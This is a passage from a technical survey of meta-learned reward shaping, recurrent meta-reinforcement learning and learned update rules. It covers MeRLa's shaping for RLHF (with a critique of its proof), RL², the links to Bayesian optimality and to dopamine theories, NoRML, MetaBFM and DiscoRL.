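The comparisons with a frozen potential avoid this problem, since the new agent starts with random weights. In 2021 Zou and colleagues ran these comparisons on CartPole, on 8 by 8 mazes with a reward only at the goal, and on CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels. They trained on 1,000 mazes and 2,000 CoinRun levels, then tested on 40 new mazes and 1,000 new levels. New agents learned faster with the learned potential than without shaping, and faster than with a potential from a single network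 trained on all tasks at once. In the mazes, the learned potential also beat potentials based on the straight-line or city-block distance to the goal, perhaps because those distances ignore walls. Zou and colleagues show the gains as learning curves and give no summary numbers.

They also compared it with a version of the learned reward from *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, which did worse with the same amount of meta-training but caught up when given much more. The comparison therefore shows that their reward needs less meta-training, but it gives little evidence about which kind of reward is better in the end.

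The theorem does not guarantee fast learning. Any potential, even a random one, preserves the best policy, but in the mazes the median return with a random potential stayed at zero throughout the comparison.

The mazes were favourable to a frozen potential because the network receives a map with the goal marked on it, so the potential can already direct the agent to a different place in each maze. If half of all corridors had their reward at the left end and half at the right, and the state did not show which, no single potential could fit both, and the network would have to adapt first. Zou and colleagues expect their method to fail across very different tasks, such as pushing, sliding and pressing with a robot hand. The method also requires all tasks to share one state format. *HMRL* (2020) relaxes this requirement by learning to map each environment's states into a common set, on which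 it defines the potential.

### Shaping rewards for a language model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the agent is a language model, and a reward model fitted to people's preferences scores each finished answer. Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a single-author preprint from July, adds a learned shaping term to that score. The method's name is MeRLa. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the composite reward is

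$$\hat R(x,y) = R_{\text{base}}(x,y) + \alpha\,\Phi(x,y),$$

with $\alpha = 0.3$ in the experiments. The base reward model stays fixed. A small network computes $\Phi$ (here the whole shaping term, where earlier it stood for the potential) from representations of the prompt and answer, which it takes from a frozen copy of the language model.

Chu trains the network on 64 auxiliary tasks with three objectives: the composite reward should be higher for the preferred of two answers, the rewards in a batch should be well spread out, and $\Phi$ should stay close to a sum of potential differences. Chu then freezes the network and trains the language model on the composite reward, so the base reward is still needed throughout.

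The published algorithm first trains the network by ordinary gradient descent on preference pairs from many tasks. No language model learns from the shaped reward until that training is finished, so this phase doesn't measure whether the shaping helps an agent learn. Chu describes the method as two nested loops, with reinforcement learning on each task in the inner one, but the published algorithm has no such loop.

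The experiments start from LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and mostly use GRPO, an algorithm that generates several answers to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. DAPO is a later algorithm of the same kind.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 (% wins) | MT-Bench | MATH (% correct) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 61.0 | 7.12 | 34.2 | 54.2 |
| GRPO | 84.3 | 8.58 | 44.5 | 74.8 |
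| DAPO | 86.9 | 8.81 | 47.8 | 77.3 |
| GRPO with MeRLa | 90.8 | 9.14 | 53.4 | 81.2 |

AlpacaEval and MT-Bench use a language model to judge answers, while MATH tests mathematics and IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions. Chu also reports smaller gains when the base reward is stronger. With an ensemble of five reward models as the base, for example, the AlpacaEval score rose from 88.5% to 92.0%.

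The AlpacaEval scores are much higher than those published elsewhere. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists a length-controlled win rate of 34.4% for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which is almost nine times as large as Chu's base model, yet the base model starts at 61.0%. A July 2024 table in Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?* gives 10.4% for Gemma Instruct, which is about the same size as Chu's model. These are secondary sources, but the gap is very wide. A win rate depends on the model used for comparison, and Chu names only the judge, GPT-4-Turbo. The AlpacaEval project page describes a comparison with Davinci003, an old OpenAI model weak enough that comparing against it would raise every score. The differences between rows could still be real if Chu measured them all in the same way, but they come from three runs with one base model.

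### Does MeRLa keep the best policy?

Chu claims that any policy that is optimal under the base reward remains optimal under the composite one. The argument breaks the shaping term down by token, a token being a word or part of a word. Write $\varphi(x, y_{\le t})$ for the potential of the prompt plus the first $t$ tokens of the answer. Then

$$\Phi(x,y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\gamma\,\varphi(x,y_{\le t}) - \varphi(x,y_{\le t-1})\right].$$

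With a discount of 1, this telescopes to $\varphi(x,y) - \varphi(x)$, the potential of the finished answer minus that of the prompt. Only the first term varies between answers. Suppose two answers have base rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 and final potentials of 0 and 1. Apart from the shared constant, their composite rewards are 1.0 and 1.2, so the answer with the lower base reward scores higher. The policy affects the sum because it writes the answer, which is the last state. Chu overlooks this in the proof sketch, concluding that the policy has no effect because the sum depends only on the first and last states. Grześ's example of the two endings shows the same mistake.

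Chu states the theorem for discounts below 1, where the problem is worse. The sum over tokens has no discount weights, so the intermediate terms don't cancel. Even a final potential of zero would leave a remainder that depends on the answer.

The penalty that keeps $\Phi$ close to this form doesn't solve the problem, because any score for finished answers already has the form when the discount is 1. The form is satisfied by setting the potential of each finished answer to its score and all other potentials to zero. Chu treats the final penalty of 0.0034 as evidence that the ranking of answers hardly changes, but even a penalty of zero would be compatible with any ranking.

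If the final potential were instead fixed at zero, as the theorem of Ng and colleagues requires, then with a discount of 1 the shaping term would be $-\varphi(x)$, a constant for each prompt. GRPO subtracts the average reward of the answers to the same prompt, so this constant would cancel and the shaping would have no effect. It would also cancel in the preference objective, so the network would learn nothing from that objective. Any real gain from MeRLa in these experiments must therefore come from changing the relative rewards of answers to the same prompt, as a second reward model would. That may well be useful, but the language model can then exploit errors in the shaping network just as it can exploit errors in the base reward.

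Chu also argues that MeRLa can't reduce expected performance, because the best policy stays the same. But expected performance can fall even when the best policy does stay the same, as it did with the random potentials in the mazes.

A version that kept the guarantee would set the potential of every finished answer to zero and add the potential differences to the reward token by token. The learning algorithm would need to credit individual tokens before the answer was complete, for example by using a value function for unfinished answers. Chu lists token-level shaping as future work.

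## Recurrent networks that learn reward predictions without changing their weights

A frozen potential cannot suit corridors whose reward may be at either end, because the right prediction depends on what the agent has already found in the corridor. A recurrent network can remember this. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016), which appeared at about the same time, trained such networks on many tasks by ordinary reinforcement learning. The networks then kept learning on new tasks with their weights frozen.

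The designer fixes the extrinsic reward and the range of tasks. The outer loop learns how to predict reward from recent experience and how to act on the prediction. The agent still needs the extrinsic reward in every new task, because the network takes it as an input.

### Learning in the memory

The network's memory is a list of numbers, $h$. At each step, the network combines this memory with the current state, the last action and the last reward, together written $x_t$, to produce a new memory and an output:

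$$h_t = g_w(x_t, h_{t-1}), \qquad y_t = f_w(x_t, h_{t-1})$$

The output $y_t$ sets the probability of each action. In Wang and colleagues' version, it also includes an estimate of the return. Both functions depend on the weights $w$.

During training, the outer loop changes $w$ to raise the total reward over a lifetime, and the memory resets with each new task. As in the grid worlds of Zheng and colleagues, counting reward over the whole lifetime encourages early exploration that increases reward later. Once the experimenters freeze $w$, the inner loop consists entirely of changes in the memory $h$.

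### Learning about an arm without pulling it

Wang and colleagues tested this on two-armed bandits. In the easiest version, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Before the first pull, the network has no information about which arm is which, so each has an expected reward of 0.5.

Suppose the agent pulls A and wins. Out of 1,000 lifetimes that start with a pull of A, A is the good arm in 500, and wins in 450 of those. It is the bad arm in the other 500, and wins in 50. So A is the good arm in 450 of the 500 lifetimes that start with a win, or 90%. The expected payoffs are now

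$$A:\; 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82, \qquad B:\; 0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18.$$

The prediction for B has dropped from 0.5 to 0.18, though the agent has never tried B. A learner that updates only the arm it pulled would miss this. A temporal-difference learner with a step size of 0.1 would raise A from 0.5 to 0.55 and leave B at 0.5. Even a learner that draws the best possible conclusion about each arm separately, assuming that any payoff probability is equally likely, does not change its estimate for B:

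| First pull | A, linked arms | B, linked arms | A, separate arms | B, separate arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| A loses | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

After a win on A, the learner in the last two columns has a good reason to try B, since B might be better. In this task, trying B at that point wins only 18% of the time.

These figures are the ideal predictions. Wang and colleagues measured the networks' choices, not their predictions for each arm, but the choices were consistent with the ideal predictions. Networks trained on linked arms did better on linked arms than networks trained on independent arms did. They performed about as well as Gittins indices, a method that gives the optimal choices for independent arms. When the experimenters removed the reward from the network's inputs, performance fell to chance, even on the easiest bandit.

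Another bandit tested whether a network would give up reward for information. It had eleven arms and allowed five pulls. One of the first ten arms gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1. The eleventh gave between 0.1 and 1, and the amount indicated which arm gave 5. A first pull of the eleventh arm yields 0.55 on average, while a random pull of another arm yields 1.4. But over all five pulls, an agent that starts with the eleventh arm and then pulls the arm it indicates collects 20.55 on average, compared with 11 for one that searches the first ten arms in turn. The trained network pulled the eleventh arm once and then switched to the best one.

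### Comparison with hand-designed algorithms

Duan and colleagues compared RL² with standard bandit algorithms on independent arms. Thompson sampling draws a guess about each arm from its current beliefs and picks the arm with the highest guess. UCB1 adds a bonus for arms that it has rarely tried. The table gives the average total reward over 1,000 bandits with 50 arms each:

| Pulls | Random | Gittins | Thompson sampling | UCB1 | RL² |
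|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 49.8 | 85.2 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 84.9 |
| 500 | 249.6 | 463.7 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 438.9 |

RL² did best over 10 pulls but fell behind over 500. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate the Gittins method's choices, and it matched that method's performance. The network could therefore represent a good strategy, but the outer loop had failed to find it.

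The same pattern appeared in random tasks with ten states and five actions. Over 10 episodes, RL² earned 156.2 in total reward and the best hand-designed algorithm earned 150.2. Over 100 episodes, RL² earned 1,913.7 and the best hand-designed algorithm earned 1,973.9. Duan and colleagues suggest that RL² does well in short lifetimes because it stops exploring sooner. Ten episodes are too few to learn the whole task, and many of the published algorithms are designed to perform well in the long run.

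Simple recurrent agents have remained competitive with more specialised methods. Beck, Xiong and colleagues (2023) compared the two in *Recurrent Hypernetworks are Surprisingly Strong in Meta-RL* and got the best results from recurrent agents with a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. These agents' policy weights change during a lifetime, but the trained weights that generate them stay fixed.

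### Why training leads to Bayesian predictions

The count of 1,000 lifetimes also shows why training works. Among the training lifetimes that start with a win on A, the next pull of A wins 82% of the time, so a network that minimises its prediction error has to predict 0.82 for that pull. The outer loop trains the network to do this without ever calculating the probability that A is the good arm.

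Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, prove this for prediction in general. Let $\theta$ stand for the unknown task, here "A is good" or "B is good", and $x_{<t}$ for everything observed before step $t$. The prediction with the lowest average loss over the task distribution is

$$\pi^*(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid x_{<t})\, P(x_t \mid \theta, x_{<t}).$$

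The ideal prediction averages the predictions for each possible task, weighted by how probable that task is given the evidence so far. A network trained on sampled tasks approximates this average without explicitly computing the weights $P(\theta \mid x_{<t})$. When the network also chooses actions, the corresponding ideal is a Bayes-optimal agent, which explores exactly as much as it needs to earn the highest possible average return over the task distribution.

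The result holds only if the new task comes from the distribution used in training, the network can represent the ideal strategy, and the outer loop finds that strategy. In the RL² results over 500 pulls, the outer loop did not find it.

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the theory on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, each 20 steps long and with a known ideal solution. The ten networks they trained on each task behaved almost exactly like the ideal agent.

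Mikulik and colleagues also compared how the two kinds of agent store what they have seen. For a bandit with independent arms that pay 0 or 1, the ideal agent only has to count the wins and losses on each arm. They trained a second network to translate the recurrent network's memory into these counts, and the translated memory led to nearly the same behaviour. Translation in the other direction was less accurate, probably because the recurrent network keeps details that it doesn't need. For example, the ideal predictor of coin flips treats heads–tails–heads and tails–heads–heads as the same evidence, but the network may store them differently.

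On the bandit tasks, the match in memory alone is weak evidence, because the memories of untrained networks were also easy to translate. An untrained recurrent network tends to give every history its own pattern of activity, from which another network can recover the counts. The match in behaviour is more convincing. In *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, Alver and Precup (2021) similarly conclude from several small experiments that the network's activity serves as a belief about which task it is in.

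A belief of this kind can be badly wrong outside the training distribution. Suppose a network has learned that, in every task, one of two arms, A or B, gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. If both arms then give rewards with probability 0.1, an ideal learner for the training tasks would treat each unrewarded pull of one arm as evidence for the other. It could switch between them indefinitely without concluding that both are bad. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes the general problem that a Bayes-optimal agent acts in a new situation as if it knew how uncertain it was.

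Wang and colleagues found a milder version of this. Networks trained on linked arms did worse on independent arms than networks trained on independent arms. However, the networks trained on linked arms still did well with other payoff probabilities as long as the arms were linked in the same way. For example, networks trained on probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 did well on 0.6 and 0.4.

### Dopamine as the outer loop

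In the standard account, dopamine signals a temporal-difference error that gradually strengthens or weakens connections between neurons. But recordings from the prefrontal cortex show that neurons there also track recent choices, rewards and values. The brain therefore seems to have two systems for learning from reward. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Nature Neuroscience* that the dopamine system trains the prefrontal one.

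In this theory, the prefrontal cortex and the deeper brain areas connected to it form a recurrent network that receives information about recent actions and rewards. Dopamine slowly adjusts the connections in this network over a long series of related tasks, which is the outer loop of learning. The network's changing activity handles the fast learning within each task, which is the inner loop.

The theory offers an explanation for a puzzling result that resembles the example with two linked arms. In an experiment by Bromberg-Martin and colleagues, monkeys looked at a target that appeared on the left or the right. Only one side brought juice, and the rewarded side switched from time to time. After a monkey experienced the switch on one side, its dopamine neurons responded differently the next time the target appeared on the other side, before the monkey had experienced the new outcome there.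 A temporal-difference learner with a separate estimate for each side would have had to experience both new outcomes to update both estimates.

Wang and Kurth-Nelson trained a recurrent network on this task and froze its weights. The network's temporal-difference errors showed the same effect because they depend on its reward predictions, and the network had learned how the two sides are linked. However, the monkeys' dopamine responses were smaller for inferred values than for experienced ones, and the network's errors did not show this difference.

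The two-step task tests whether a learner takes account of how its actions lead to reward. In the 2016 version, action 1 leads to state X with probability 0.75 and to state Y with probability 0.25, while action 2 has these probabilities reversed. One of the two states pays with probability 0.9 and the other with 0.1. Suppose the agent takes action 2, lands in X by chance and wins. A simple learner that strengthens whatever action came before a reward will repeat action 2. But the win raises the expected payoff of X to 0.82 and lowers that of Y to 0.18, so the better choice is action 1:

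$$\text{action 1:}\; 0.75 \times 0.82 + 0.25 \times 0.18 = 0.66, \qquad \text{action 2:}\; 0.34.$$

Humans and rats usually behave as though they make this calculation, which neuroscientists call model-based behaviour. The frozen networks did too, although a simple, model-free algorithm had trained their weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that this pattern of choices can have other explanations. The 2018 paper therefore examined the effects of several earlier trials, which ruled out one model-free alternative. In the network that Wang and Kurth-Nelson analysed most closely, a model-based algorithm accounted for 89% of the variation in the temporal-difference errors, and a model-free algorithm for almost none.

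The other simulations covered a wide range of findings:

- Units in the network represented the last action, the last reward and the current value, as neurons in monkeys' prefrontal cortex do.
- The network learned faster when payoffs changed often, as humans do. Its effective learning rate was thousands of times higher than the 0.00005 used to train its weights.
- In a version of Harry Harlow's experiments from the 1940s, the network had to find out which of two new images brought a reward. After training, a single trial was enough, as it had been for Harlow's monkeys. Only 14 of 50 networks reached this level, and the published learning curve is an average of those 14.
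- In another experiment, researchers had blocked or triggered dopamine release while rats chose between levers, which changed the rats' preferences. The simulation reproduced this with frozen weights by feeding an altered error signal into the network. Dopamine may therefore affect choices by informing the prefrontal network about rewards, as well as by changing connections.

These results make the theory plausible, but the simulations were designed to reproduce general patterns, not to fit data closely, and most of them treated the whole prefrontal cortex as one uniform network. Wang and Kurth-Nelson proposed direct tests. If the theory is right, disrupting dopamine signals early in training should prevent model-based behaviour from developing, and inactivating the prefrontal cortex should remove inferred values from the dopamine signal.

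### Later evidence from brains

The best support so far comes from Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*. They trained mice on a task in which the better of two choices kept switching, and over many sessions the mice got better at following the switches. Blocking a form of plasticity in the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, prevented this improvement. In mice that were already experts, blocking plasticity did not prevent learning from trial to trial, but inactivating the region impaired them. This fits a network that becomes a good learner by changing its connections and then learns through its activity alone. Because the experiment didn't block dopamine, it doesn't show that dopamine is the training signal.

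*Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics* (Sun, Comrie and colleagues, 2026) also links learning to learn with changes in prefrontal activity. This finding agrees with the theory, but such changes could have other causes.

Accounts also differ on where meta-learning happens. *Dorsal anterior cingulate-brainstem ensemble as a reinforcement meta-learner* (2018) assigns it to a circuit that connects the brainstem with the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region further back on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. This region seems to help regulate effort and how readily the brain changes. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning reconciles surprise, value, and control in the anterior cingulate cortex* (Vriens, Vassena and colleagues, 2025) uses meta-learning to reconcile findings about the region's role in surprise with findings about its role in cognitive control, and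 notes that researchers still disagree about what the region does. The accounts could all be partly right, since different circuits may control different aspects of learning.

### Adapting when no reward arrives

The frozen networks perform at chance without a reward input, but an agent can detect some changes without any reward. If someone reverses the motors of the robot in the corridor, the robot can discover this by choosing "right" in C and arriving in B. *NoRML* (No-Reward Meta Learning; Yang, Caluwaerts and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for such cases, where the goal stays the same in every task but the way the agent's actions or sensors work varies.

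NoRML extends MAML, so the policy's weights do change in the inner loop. A second network, with weights $\psi$, takes in a state, an action and the next state, and outputs a learned advantage, written $A_t$ for the action at step $t$. The agent tries out its starting policy in the new task and then makes one update:

$$\theta' = \theta + \theta_{\text{offset}} + \alpha \sum_t A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

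The offset is a learned shift, the same for all tasks, that lets the agent explore with one policy and then act with a rather different one. The outer loop trains $\theta$, $\psi$ and the offset on the extrinsic reward that the updated policy earns. The designer therefore still specifies the extrinsic reward, but a new agent no longer needs it.

The learned advantage only has to produce a good update, even if it differs from the true advantage. *Unsupervised Meta-Testing with Conditional Neural Processes for Hybrid Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which builds on NoRML, therefore calls it a pseudo-advantage.

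Yang and colleagues compared NoRML with MAML, which did receive rewards while adapting, in three simulated tasks:

- A point had to move to a goal, but an unknown angle rotated all its movements. With frequent rewards, the two methods did about equally well. When the reward was −1 per step until the point reached the goal, MAML did much worse. NoRML still learned to give the highest scores to movements towards the goal.
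- In CartPole, the sensor was off by up to 10 degrees. Both methods reached the maximum score, and NoRML needed less training.
- In HalfCheetah, the signals to the two hip joints could be swapped. NoRML clearly did better than MAML, and a single practice run was enough for reasonable performance, while MAML needed at least five. A policy trained to cope with both wirings without adapting earned about as much as NoRML but ran less steadily.

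The agent did well without reward, but the outer loop had trained it on the same kinds of change. RL² failed with reversed controls in the grid worlds of Zheng and colleagues, where no training task had reversed the controls. NoRML also cannot detect a change in the goal. If the corridor's reward moves from the right exit to the left one, every step still leads to the same cell, so the learned advantage keeps sending the robot to the right.

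### Rewards unlike those in training

A recurrent agent that receives rewards can learn that the goal has moved if it has trained on similar goals. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, examined what happens without such training, using a 9 by 9 grid in which each cell has its own reward and the cells can be rearranged. A version of RL² adapted to new rewards only after training on many different reward functions.

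Their alternative is to predict something more general than reward. A behaviour foundation model learns without rewards. It describes each state by a list of features $\phi(s)$ and predicts how much of each feature the agent will encounter in future, with the usual discounting. It assumes that any reward is approximately a weighted sum of the features, $r(s) \approx \phi(s)^\top z$. If $\psi(s,a,z)$ is the prediction for the policy suited to the weights $z$, then the expected return is

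$$Q(s,a,z) = \psi(s,a,z)^\top z.$$

In the corridor, the features could record which cell the robot is in, so $\psi$ would predict its discounted visits to each cell. If a new task gives a reward of 2 for every visit to D, the expected return is twice the predicted discounted visits to D. The robot only has to learn the new weights $z$, which it can estimate from the rewards it receives. In the grid, such models adapted to new rewards when the arrangement of cells stayed the same, but failed when trained on several arrangements.

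The hybrid method, MetaBFM, adds a network that works out from experience how the current environment behaves. It trains one policy to maximise

$$(1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{features}} + \alpha\,Q_{\text{reward}},$$

where $Q_{\text{features}}$ comes from the feature predictions and $Q_{\text{reward}}$ from an ordinary value function, trained on extrinsic reward and a bonus for exploration. The value of $\alpha$ varies during training, and the experimenter sets it at test time. At one extreme the agent resembles RL². At the other, it relies on the weights $z$ that it estimates from the new rewards. The extrinsic reward is needed in both cases.

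In one test, agents steered towards a hidden goal through an unknown wind, and the training goals never lay in the upper-left quarter of the area. When goals were placed there, MetaBFM with estimated weights did much better than the RL²-like baseline. It kept improving for more than 20 episodes, although its training lifetimes had lasted only three episodes. In another test, a simulated two-legged walker trained on 10,000 variations of its body and surroundings, with a reward only for walking. The baseline could not adapt to rewards for walking backwards, crouching or walking in a crouch, while MetaBFM improved with practice. On ordinary walking, however, MetaBFM did clearly worse when it relied on the estimated weights than when it followed the reward as in training.

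The hardest test used Meta-World, with 45 kinds of task for training and five for testing. MetaBFM roughly matched the baseline on the training tasks but failed on all five new ones in every setting. When the experimenters instead rewarded the robot arm for reaching hidden positions it had already visited while exploring, the estimated weights worked across all 50 environments, but the reward-following setting stayed close to chance. The agent could pursue an unfamiliar reward if it already knew the movements required, but could not work out a new manipulation skill from the reward alone.

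## DiscoRL, a learning rule that chooses its own predictions

DiscoRL, which a team at Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2025, learns the rule that updates an agent's weights. The agent's weights change as it learns each new task, whereas the networks in RL² keep their weights frozen and change only their memory. DiscoRL's rule also determines part of what the agent predicts. The designer fixes the extrinsic reward and the training environments, and a new agent needs the extrinsic reward throughout training.

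Two earlier methods led up to DiscoRL, and several of the same researchers worked on them. One tuned two numbers in a hand-written update rule, and the other learned a whole update rule on toy tasks.

### Tuning the return

In 2018, Zhongwen Xu, Hado van Hasselt and David Silver used meta-gradients to tune the way an agent computes its return. People normally choose the discount $\gamma$ in advance, along with a second setting, $\lambda$, that controls how much the agent relies on its own predictions. With both settings, the target for the value of state $S_t$ is

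$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma\left[(1-\lambda)\,V(S_{t+1}) + \lambda\, G_{t+1}\right].$$

At $\lambda = 0$ this is the target of temporal-difference learning, and at $\lambda = 1$ it is the return the agent received. Suppose the robot in the five-cell corridor has estimates of 0.8 for D and 0.9 for E, and walks straight out to the right from C. With a discount of 0.9, the target for C is 0.72 at $\lambda = 0$, about 0.745 at $\lambda = 0.5$, and 0.81 at $\lambda = 1$.

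Both settings appear in the formula, so a program can calculate how a small change in either would have altered the agent's update and, through it, the later return. This is the chain rule from LIRPG, applied to two numbers instead of a reward network. The outer loop has to score the agent with a fixed discount. Otherwise it could lift the return of a straight walk from 0.81 to 1 by raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 1, without changing the robot's behavior.

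*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026), an outside audit of DiscoRL, starts the history of learned update rules with this method. The agent still predicts discounted reward, as every value function does. It needs the extrinsic reward throughout, and the outer loop changes only how the agent weighs that reward.

### Learning what to predict

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel et al., 2020) investigated whether an outer loop could find alternatives to value functions and temporal-difference learning. In its method, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), the agent outputs a policy and some predictions with no predefined meaning. The outer loop learns a rule that determines both what the agent predicts and how it uses the predictions to improve its policy.

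LPG learned its own substitute for a value function. It also learned to bootstrap, which means training a prediction on later predictions, as temporal-difference learning does. The outer loop used only toy environments, such as grid worlds, but the finished rule could also train agents on Atari games. Its Atari performance was "non-trivial", according to Oh, Hessel and colleagues, but people had already written much stronger rules for those games.

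Jackson, Jiang and colleagues thought that rules like LPG still generalised too poorly, so in *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* they changed the training environments. Their method chooses grid worlds during training based on how far the learned rule falls short of a reference algorithm. DiscoRL's designers instead trained their rule on full-scale games.

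### What a DiscoRL agent outputs

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) kept LPG's idea of predictions without a preset meaning and added some with a fixed one. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a detailed summary of the *Nature* paper on a personal website, lists five outputs:

| Output | Input | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| $\pi(s)$ | Observation | Probability of each action |
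| $q(s,a)$ | Observation and action | Expected return after the action |
| $p(s,a)$ | Observation and action | The agent's policy one step later |
| $y(s)$ | Observation | None set in advance |
| $z(s,a)$ | Observation and action | None set in advance |

In the released version, a prediction without a preset meaning is a list of 600 numbers, which the agent converts into probabilities. These numbers mean nothing at the start of discovery and acquire a meaning only through the targets that the learned rule sets for them, much as $V$ means "expected return" only because temporal-difference learning keeps correcting it towards the return.

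### From a trajectory to a set of targets

A neural network called the meta-network takes the place of the written update rule. It reads a short segment of the agent's experience from the end to the beginning. At each step it receives the agent's outputs, the reward, and a signal that shows whether the episode has ended. It then outputs three targets: $\hat\pi$ for the policy, and $\hat y$ and $\hat z$ for the two open-ended predictions. The agent changes its weights $\theta$ to bring its outputs closer to these targets, by reducing the loss

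$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{aux}}(\theta) + \sum_{x \,\in\, \{\pi,\, y,\, z\}} \mathbb{E}\left[D(\hat x, x_\theta)\right].$$

Here $x$ stands for each of the three outputs in turn, $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and $L_{\text{aux}}$ trains $q$ and $p$ towards targets that people defined.

Suppose the robot goes right from C with probability 0.5 and the meta-network outputs a target of 0.7. The slope of $D$ with respect to each action's score is the current probability minus the target, which is −0.2 for right and 0.2 for left. A gradient step of size 1 raises right's score by 0.2 and lowers left's by the same amount. The robot then goes right about 60% of the time.

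The meta-network does not receive the screen image or any other observation directly, so the same rule can train agents with different observation formats and available actions. The reward networks of Zheng and colleagues lacked this flexibility.

The rule is small by current standards, with 754,778 parameters according to *disco-103*, Asystemoffields' third-party conversion of the released network to another programming framework. According to Luo, it has two recurrent memories. One runs over the segment that the meta-network processes. The other persists across updates throughout the agent's lifetime, so the rule can respond differently to the same experience early and late in training.

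### How bootstrapping can arise

Nobody wrote bootstrapping into the targets for $y$ and $z$. But because the meta-network reads each segment backwards, it has already read the prediction for the next state when it produces the target for the present one. If $y$ were a single number, one rule that the meta-network could represent would be

$$\hat y_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma\, y(S_{t+1}),$$

which is temporal-difference learning. It could also replace the reward $R_{t+1}$ with the entropy of the policy in the next state, a measure of how randomly the agent acts there. For two actions, the entropy is 0.69 if the agent flips a coin and 0 if its choice is certain. The agent would then learn to predict how random its own behaviour was about to be.

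Such a rule helps when a reward lies beyond the end of the segment. A segment might contain 28 steps, as in a small rerun of the procedure in Gaspard's *GREMLIN* (2026). If the targets depended only on rewards within those steps, they could not prepare the agent for a reward 100 steps away. A rule that copies information from later predictions to earlier ones can prepare the agent for that reward over many updates, so its agents earn more reward and the outer loop would favour it. But the action values $q$ already carry some information about distant rewards, because people built bootstrapping into their target, so the other predictions need not have developed bootstrapping too.

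According to the *Paper Notes* summary, the targets for the current step changed substantially when the researchers altered the agent's predictions for later steps. This is direct evidence that the meta-network uses later predictions to set earlier targets.

### A population of agents

The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first it is a random update rule and its agents learn almost nothing. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues improve it with a large population of agents, each in its own environment. All the agents use the same meta-network. The outer loop estimates how well they perform after their updates and changes the meta-network's weights $\eta$ in the direction of

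$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\partial \theta_i}{\partial \eta}\,\frac{\partial J_i}{\partial \theta_i}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of agents, $\theta_i$ are the weights of agent $i$, and $J_i$ is its expected extrinsic return. The two factors are the same as in LIRPG, except that the update rule replaces the learned reward. The average now covers many agents and games, so a change to the rule that helps in one game but harms most others tends to lower the average return.

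The calculation goes back through a limited window of updates, as it did for the learned rewards of Zheng and colleagues, and probably has the same short-sightedness. Agents trained for 20, 50, 100 or 200 million steps before being replaced, according to Gaspard. Mixing lifetimes exposes the rule to both beginners and agents that already play well.

To save memory, the DiscoRL team used the differentiation method from *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*. In that paper's tests, the method reduced memory use by more than a factor of ten and running time by up to 25%.

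Discovery uses the extrinsic reward in three ways. The meta-network receives it as an input at every step, the target for $q$ includes it, and the outer loop uses the return to score the rule. After discovery, the researchers freeze the meta-network and no longer score the rule, but a new agent still needs the reward for the other two uses. In a new task without reward, the rule would have no information about what the agent should achieve.

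### Results on Atari and on unseen games

The first rule, Disco57, was learned from 57 Atari games. New agents trained with it reached an interquartile mean of 13.86 on the same games. This measure rescales each score so that random play is 0 and a human player is 1, drops the highest and lowest quarters of the scores, and averages the rest. Across the middle half of the scores, agents beat random play by an average of about 14 times the human's margin. Many Atari games have no natural maximum score, so this doesn't mean that the agents were 14 times as skilled.

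Disco57 outperformed every published hand-designed rule in the comparison. It also took less time to run than MuZero, a DeepMind algorithm that learns a model of the game and plans with it. But the outer loop had developed the rule on the same Atari games used in the comparison. Although the new agents started from scratch and the rule contained no policy for any game, the rule may have suited the rewards and episode lengths that these games share.

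Tests on unseen benchmarks are therefore more informative. Disco57 beat the existing published methods on ProcGen, a set of games with computer-generated levels. It was competitive on Crafter, a survival game. In NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game, it would have placed third in a 2021 competition, without using reward shaping or hand-made subtasks for that game.

The second rule, Disco103, was also discovered using ProcGen and DMLab-30, a set of first-person 3D tasks. It did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on every other benchmark in the main comparison. It reached human level on Crafter and came close to MuZero on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Neither game was used to discover either rule.

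Oh, Kemaev and colleagues conclude that discovery improves with the number, variety and complexity of the environments, and with the amount of experience. The comparison between the two rules fits this claim, but it can't separate the causes, because Disco103 also had more agents and more computation:

| | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | 57 | 103 |
| Agents in the population | 128 | 206 |
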